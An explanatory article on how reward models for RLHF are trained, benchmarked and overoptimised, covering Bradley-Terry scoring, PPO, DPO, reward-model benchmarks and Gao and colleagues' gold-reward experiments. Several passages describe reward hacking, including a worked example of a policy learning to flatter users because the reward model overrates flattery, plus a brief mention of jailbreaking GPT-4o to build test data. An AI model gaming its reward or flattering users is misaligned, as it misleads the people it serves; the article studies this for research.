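# Judging reward models by the language models they train

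## What does a reward model do when a language model is trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly through reinforcement learning, which means adjusting a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The literature calls the system being trained the policy, which in RLHF is the language model.

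Developers learn the reward from human preferences because nobody knows how to write it down for most of what people ask of a language model. A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go, but no such code can determine whether an explanation of a tax form is helpful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem that lacks only the reward, which developers have to construct from data. Hand-written rewards also tend to contain loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that quit early to avoid a penalty.

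Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to all the kinds of instructions that OpenAI's customers submitted, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

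### From comparisons to scores

To train InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which produced the initial policy. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer. The team then built a reward model of 6 billion parameters from a language model that had already been trained on the demonstrations. They removed its final layer, which predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. Finally, they trained the initial policy using that number as the reward.

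The contractors never supplied a number themselves. They only said which answer was better, so something has to connect a choice between two answers to a score for each. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

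$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the labels people actually gave are most probable. In practice that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

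averaged over the preference pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer.

Suppose a reward model gives two answers the scores 2.0 and 0.9. The implied chance that a person prefers the first answer is $\sigma(2.0 - 0.9)$, or about 75%. The pair adds 0.29 to the loss if the labeller preferred the first answer and 1.39 if they preferred the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

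Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even a shift that varies from prompt to prompt changes neither the implied preferences nor the best policy. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of the human demonstrations.

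Multiplying both scores by a constant does change the implied probability. Doubling them, to 4.0 and 1.8, raises it from 75% to 90%, while dividing the original scores by ten lowers it to 53%. The first answer still scores higher in all three cases, as it would after multiplication by any positive constant. A test that checks only which answer scores higher therefore gives the same result for all three reward models, although one implies near-indifference and another a strong preference.

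### Three uses for the scores

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy isn't trained, so the reward model only has to judge answers from the initial policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all has no effect.

Selection does change which answers come out, though, and the usual measure of that change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

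$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the new policy and the initial one is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the initial one would rarely have written. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for best-of-N. This is 1.8 for N = 16 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the initial policy even when the search takes a great deal of compute.

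Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does change the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while holding each single update to a small step. Then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. The quantity that it maximises is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

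The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate on answers like those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from them.

Scoring answers reliably is harder for a reward model in PPO than in best-of-N, because the policy keeps changing in response to earlier scores. Its answers can end up far from the ones that people compared. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from policies that had only been trained to imitate demonstrations, and a smaller share came from policies already trained with PPO. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model, but that means paying for labels again. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved the policy much further from its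 starting point, measured in KL divergence, than best-of-N did. Best-of-N searches near the initial policy, while each PPO update starts from where the last one ended.

The size of the score differences also matters here. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the two answers from before score 2.0 and 0.9, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. Doubling the scores raises that factor to about 9. Two reward models that rank every pair the same way can therefore lead to quite different policies. If one model's scores are a constant multiple of the other's, a developer can cancel the difference by scaling $\beta$ by the same factor. But real reward models differ less uniformly, with wide score gaps on some prompts and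 narrow ones on others.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from that same formula and runs it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x)$$

The last term is awkward to compute, because it involves a sum over all possible answers. But Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward in it:

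$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. It needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, so the policy does not have to generate any text during training.

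DPO is designed to train a language model without a reward model, but developers can still use one to label the preference pairs, which is cheaper than hiring a team of contractors. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and marks a higher-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The reward model therefore scores only one batch of answers before training begins, usually from the initial policy and sometimes from other models. Online variants sample and label new pairs during training, so the reward model has to score answers from a changing policy, as in PPO. The labels keep the order of the scores but not the gap between them, so scores of 2.0 and 0.9 produce the same training example as scores of 2.0 and 1.9.

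### Learned rewards, checkers and rubrics in 2026

Learned reward models are no longer the only source of reward. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers train on the result of the check. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a prompt. A language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the grades combine into one number. The reward therefore depends heavily on the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubric grading is increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

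*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. The company instead uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement before it gives a score, and trains it on rubric-guided data. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA sends each training sample to either a checker or a reward model. It trains a specialist chat model mainly by RLHF, using a generative reward model whose scores it averages over a rubric. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) still describes an older design, the Bradley-Terry reward model, as the typical tool for aligning a model with what people want.

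*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even when training uses a rubric, the policy learns to pass the rubric as the grader applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writers intended.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

A separate reward model has a practical advantage, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe: a developer can evaluate it on its own, before any policy has trained on it. The standard measure is accuracy. Given a test set $D$ of labelled pairs, it is the share in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher:

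$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Other tests have one right answer among four. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses that format partly because guessing then scores only 25%, which leaves more room between the scores of a strong reward model and a random one.

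A reward model can't realistically match every human label, because people disagree. In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model could exceed that figure by picking the majority's favourite more reliably than any one person does. If labellers judge independently, though, that level of agreement means that even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeller's choice at most about 84% of the time.

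A developer ultimately wants a good policy, as measured by the gold reward. This is the true standard of quality, which for a chatbot means something like its users' considered judgement. The policy trains on a proxy reward, which is the score from an imperfect reward model. Training raises the proxy reward directly, but it raises the gold reward only to the extent that the two move together. With enough training they can diverge, which is called overoptimisation.

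Having people measure the gold reward is expensive, so experimenters often use a stronger reward model instead. Gao and colleagues used a gold model of 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then measure both rewards at any point in training without human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. But the gold model is also learned and makes errors of its own, so a high score from it doesn't show that people would like the policy's outputs.

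Accuracy measures a reward model on a fixed set of answers collected in advance. But the reward model is meant to improve a policy, and under PPO the policy's answers change throughout training. Whether accuracy predicts how much the policy improves is an empirical question, and the prediction could fail in two ways. Suppose a reward model orders all thousand pairs of a test set correctly, but adds five points to any answer that congratulates the user on a brilliant question. If no answer in the test set does that, accuracy is 100%. Best-of-N will be harmless as long as the initial policy hardly ever flatters anyone, but under PPO the policy needs to flatter only a few times before the scores start to reinforce it. Conversely, a reward model may misorder pairs of dreadful answers that the policy would never write, which lowers its accuracy, and still train that policy well.

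## How are reward models scored on benchmarks?

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label for the best one. Running the benchmark takes minutes, but building it is hard because someone has to find prompts, collect answers and decide which answer is best.

### Deciding which answer is better

Researchers tested reward models on held-out parts of the human-labelled comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI released from their early RLHF work. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that disagreement between labellers limits accuracy on those pairs to between 60 and 70%.

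Some of the labels are also bad. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge every pair in Anthropic's set four times. They removed pairs on which GPT-4 split two against two, pairs with a toxic chosen answer, and pairs with identical or empty answers. On one helpfulness portion of the cleaned set, the ten reward models they tested scored from 25% to 80%. Where GPT-4 consistently preferred the answer that the human had rejected, the team kept the pair and used GPT-4's choice, so a high score on the cleaned set largely means agreement with GPT-4.

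For code and much of mathematics, a program can check whether a response is correct by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known solution. This gives clean labels, but only for tasks that can be checked this way.

Language-model judges work on any prompt and cost little, but the test then reflects the judge's preferences. Later benchmarks cover images, retrieval, agents and law, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) mentions an earlier legal benchmark whose labels come only from language-model judges.

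A benchmark builder can also have a language model insert a mistake into a good answer, so the builder knows which version is worse. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* argues that such pairs don't resemble the answers a reward model has to score during RLHF, and takes its preference labels from real users' votes instead.

### RewardBench

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench in March 2024. Its launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), calls it the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four areas, and nearly all the prompts come from existing test sets.

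The Chat area (358 prompts) mostly pairs a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the much smaller Alpaca 7B. Chat Hard (456) consists largely of trick items in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different instruction. In Safety (740), the reward model should prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and an answer when the request only sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Reasoning (1,431) pairs working code with buggy code in six programming languages, and pairs reference solutions to maths problems with incorrect ones from a language model.

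Lambert and colleagues average the four areas with equal weight, so one Chat prompt moves the final score about four times as much as a typical Reasoning prompt. Within Reasoning, they give the 447 maths prompts as much total weight as the 984 coding prompts. The original score also included a fifth area, made up of the older human-labelled test sets, at half weight. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leader in mid-2024, scores 89.0 with the older sets and 90.8 without them.

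The scores for separate areas are more informative than the average. The popular reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3 scored 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard. Nearly every model near the top of the leaderboard scored above 90% on Chat, which isn't surprising because the two answers come from language models of very different strength. A reward model could get many of those items right by recognising how a strong language model writes, without understanding the claims in either answer.

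### RM-Bench and RMB

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed that shortcut in *RM-Bench* by having GPT-4o write both answers in most of the benchmark. For chat prompts, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer, so those errors are natural.

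GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each version of the correct answer is compared with each version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones.

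In one example, a reward model scored one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct version, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a version that wrongly substitutes entanglement. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

The best reward model tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. Its score on the hard comparisons is worse than guessing, so style often misled the model. On these comparisons, its accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. The bias can also run the other way. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model whose own probabilities served as the reward, got 57.5% of the easy comparisons right and 69.4% of the hard ones.

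The same reward model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward scores 93.6% on RewardBench's Reasoning area, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). On RM-Bench it scored 59.8% in maths and 59.4% in code, although both benchmarks take their coding problems from the same collection. Mismatched styles probably explain little of the gap, since its overall RM-Bench accuracy was 71.4% with matched styles and 69.5% across all nine comparisons. Telling right answers from wrong ones seems to be much harder when the same language model wrote both.

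Liu, Yao and colleagues also have only limited evidence for their claim that RM-Bench strongly predicts how good the trained policy will be. Across four reward models and the policies that PPO produced with them, they found that policy results had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores. With so little data, a correlation of 0.55 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. They also used hard accuracy to predict maths and safety results but normal accuracy to predict code.

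*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) focused more on coverage. The team sorted about 3,200 prompts, most from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations called WildChat, into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models, from weak to strong, wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then scored each answer on a five-point scale. The team paired answers with different scores, leaving out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more as too easy, and ended up with over 18,000 pairs.

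Human annotators who judged a sample agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. They agreed with RewardBench's labels about as often on helpfulness (74.8%) and more often on harmlessness (89.1%), where most RewardBench pairs contrast a refusal with plainly harmful text.

RMB also introduced a second format, which imitates best-of-N selection. Each item has one winner and at least two losers, and the reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of these lists. Zhou and colleagues report that scores on the lists track actual best-of-N results better than scores on the pairs do. GPT-4o came first overall, perhaps partly because another OpenAI model supplied the labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on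 helpfulness in both formats.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It appears in the 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the Ties domain.

About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished WildChat conversations. The team compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. RewardBench and RM-Bench, by contrast, borrow prompts from tests that researchers also use to grade trained policies, so a correlation between reward-model scores and measured policy quality may come partly from the shared prompts.

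| Domain | Prompts | Wrong answers | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural mistakes and subtle errors planted on instruction | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Natural wrong solutions | Majority vote over sampled solutions, then a manual check of every item |
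| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply with a request they should decline | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | The construction itself, with a manual check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to a question with several right ones | Manual check |

Twenty language models and some human authors wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues wanted so many because they found that a reward model tends to favour text from the language model it was built on. For instance, reward models built on Llama rank Llama's answers higher than other reward models do. If one language model wrote all the answers in a benchmark, reward models built on it could have an advantage.

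Precise instruction following is an exception, where all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. If the answers came from different models, a reward model might have to compare an excellent answer that breaks the prompt's constraint with a poor one that keeps it, and it isn't obvious which one people should prefer.

The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model has no good reason to prefer red to green here, but it should prefer both to brown. The score combines two conditions. If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the first is that every correct answer outscores every wrong answer:

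$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in W} r(x,y)$$

The second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.4 and brown 1.0. The lowest-scoring correct answer, blue, beats brown by 1.4, and the correct answers differ by at most 0.6, so both conditions hold. If red scored 5.0 instead, every correct answer would still beat brown, but the spread among correct answers would be 2.6 and the second condition would fail. Training a policy on those scores would push it more strongly towards saying "red" than towards being correct.

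Unlike plain accuracy, the Ties rule depends on the distances between scores, but only on their relative sizes within a prompt. Doubling every score doesn't change the result, so the rule doesn't measure how widely a reward model's scores are spread overall.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties question counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt. Scores on the small domains are also noisy. A score near 50% on 160 instruction-following prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

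Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, since a model that scores the better response higher in 90% of pairs would score it above three worse responses only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. They aren't entirely independent, so the true effect is smaller. The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder material.

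When RewardBench 2 launched, *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (The Letter Two, 2025) listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash among the leaders. In Malik and colleagues' later table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1, followed by two 70-billion-class judges from Contextual AI at 82.1 and 80.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5. Precise instruction following is still hard, with the leader at 66.3%, while Focus is nearly solved at 98.4%. The table includes no newer generations of Claude or Gemini, so 84.1 may no longer be the highest score.

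Developers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, evaluates new reward models on RewardBench 2, RMB and JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. But published scores aren't always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses only 1,263 of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts, because it drops the Ties domain, which doesn't fit its set-up, and sets aside another 500 prompts for developing its method.

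### Planted errors and leaked prompts

RewardBench 2 includes a direct test of whether planted mistakes make a benchmark too easy. Malik and colleagues built versions of the Factuality domain with only natural mistakes, only planted mistakes, and both. The version with only natural mistakes was the hardest. Reward models seem to be good at detecting mistakes planted on request, which suggests that a benchmark full of them overstates the models' ability. The team still used both kinds because natural mistakes alone would have left too few prompts.

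Leakage of benchmark prompts into training data is a separate problem. In 2024 Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, checked 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork that had been used to train some of the benchmark's top reward models. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* lists 673 matches with RewardBench prompts, 233 of them in the maths subset, which has 447 prompts. The list may count some prompts twice, and some matches may not be true copies, because his script counted any shared run of seven words. Lambert considered the overlap accidental. Part of the data came from Llama 3.1, which had generated prompts from an empty chat template, and he suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts. He added a warning flag to the leaderboard and released a cleaned version of the data.

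Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without any leak, by keeping whatever raises the score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed flat. Of the top 20 models on the leaderboard, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. By then the top scores were also close together. The new method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* raised the best score in its comparison from 93.1 to 93.6, a gain of about the standard error of a single RewardBench score.

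Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained 120 reward models without tuning them to either benchmark, and the models that scored higher on RewardBench also tended to score higher on RewardBench 2. The correlation was weaker among other developers' models, which they suggested may be because people had optimised for the first RewardBench. That's plausible, but their own models included some deliberately bad ones, and a wider range of quality makes any correlation look stronger.

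In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang tried a sharper test on an experimental Skywork model. He was suspicious of the model, which had beaten the previous best on every benchmark and whose training data the company had not released. One part of JudgeBench tells the answering model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction doesn't affect which answer is right, so Wang deleted it and the repeated letters. The experimental model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. On 154 questions, that is about 21 fewer correct judgements for the experimental model and seven to nine fewer for each of the others.

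Wang says the result suggests contamination is possible but doesn't prove it. The RewardBench 2 leader, one of the four comparison models, was trained on a smaller selection of the same data and had the smallest drop. He proposes that leaderboards mark which developers disclose their training data, and that some benchmarks keep their questions secret. He also suggests training the same language model with each reward model and comparing the results, but thinks this would take a lot of resources.

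### What accuracy is good for

The main argument for measuring accuracy is that it takes much less computation than full RLHF training. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes on one with 70 billion. A developer can therefore run it on every version of a reward model, which is impossible with full training. The questions are also the same each time, so two teams can check each other's numbers, and a change in score reflects the reward model rather than chance differences between training runs.

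Developers can use scores by domain to see what to fix. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point on two different preference datasets. The model trained on data from Ai2's Tulu project scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus, while the one trained on Skywork's data scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Their averages were much closer, at 63.5 and 66.7. A model trained on both datasets averaged 68.2. Lambert told VentureBeat, in *Your AI models are failing in production*, that users should choose a reward model by the dimensions that matter most to them instead of by one overall score.

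Accuracy also reveals outright failures. RewardBench 2 reports that a reward model trained on deliberately flipped preferences scored 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who had accidentally swapped the chosen and rejected columns in a data file would discover the mistake within minutes by running the benchmark.

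## What happens when a language model is trained hard against an imperfect reward model?

Training on an imperfect reward model usually improves the policy at first and then makes it worse, while the reward model's scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues give a small example of this overoptimisation. They asked a 1.2-billion-parameter policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model to select among its answers. Best-of-N selection returned "A sponge" at N = 10, and a claim that anything full of holes can be used to stir liquid at N = 30. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, it returned a description of a tornado. Across these three answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34.

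The gold model isn't perfect either. At N = 30,000, the winning answer was about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. A clean trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

### How a policy finds the errors

A reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. These errors may roughly cancel out over a random sample of answers, but optimisation selects answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the search covers more answers, it finds ones that the reward model overrates by a larger amount.

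Under PPO, each update also makes the overrated answers more common, so the next batch contains more of them and new variations on them. Eventually the policy writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training comparisons. For example, if longer answers are always better in those comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

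Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can miss the errors that matter most. The reward model in the earlier example is perfect except for a five-point bonus for flattery. If the initial policy flatters the user in one answer out of 1,000, only about 0.2% of pairs drawn from that policy contain a flattering answer, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. A test of 1,000 pairs would include about two such pairs, and the reward model might order both correctly by luck.

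If five points are enough to beat any honest answer, best-of-16 returns flattery on 1.6% of prompts and best-of-1,000 on 63%. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective can flatter even more often. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.5$, the extra five points multiply the odds of flattery by $e^{5/\beta} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If flattering answers otherwise score like the rest, 96% of the policy's answers flatter the user, compared with 13% at $\beta = 1$.

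### The gold-reward experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically, using the gold-model design described earlier. They labelled every training pair without noise by always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

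They measured that movement as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the formula for the divergence quoted earlier. Let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so if no two answers tie,

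$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

PPO has no such formula, so they estimated the divergence from the policy's outputs. The average gold reward, counted from the initial policy's level, fitted two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and between reward models. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

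The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the initial policy's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the initial level at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the fit held that far, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

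Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models withstood optimization better. When the reward models were trained on 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ fell smoothly as their size increased, under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so a larger reward model mostly delayed the decline rather than speeding up the early gains.

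More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

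The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption with repeated rounds.

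### Validation loss and later replications

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a measurement that takes little compute could predict how robust a reward model would be to optimisation. They used validation loss, which is the reward model's average loss on pairs held out from training. Like accuracy, it measures performance on a fixed set of pairs, but it also reflects the size of the score differences. They hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever mix of model size and data had produced it. They compared validation loss with the gold score at N = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

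Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that small differences in validation loss did not predict which reward models would overoptimise. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimise under best-of-N, while others with lower losses did. This is compatible with validation loss being useful across a range of model sizes and datasets, where it can identify the very poor reward models. Choosing among five models of similar quality is much harder.

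The same team repeated the main experiment with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Gold scores followed similar trends when the team varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data. They call this a qualitative reproduction, so it supports the rise and fall in gold scores more than the exact formulas. They could test best-of-N only up to N = 12,500, a range in which overoptimisation was hard to see, so they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to make it more visible. Some of their PPO policies failed obviously. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one named the right airport and then repeated for a long paragraph that it was a major hub.

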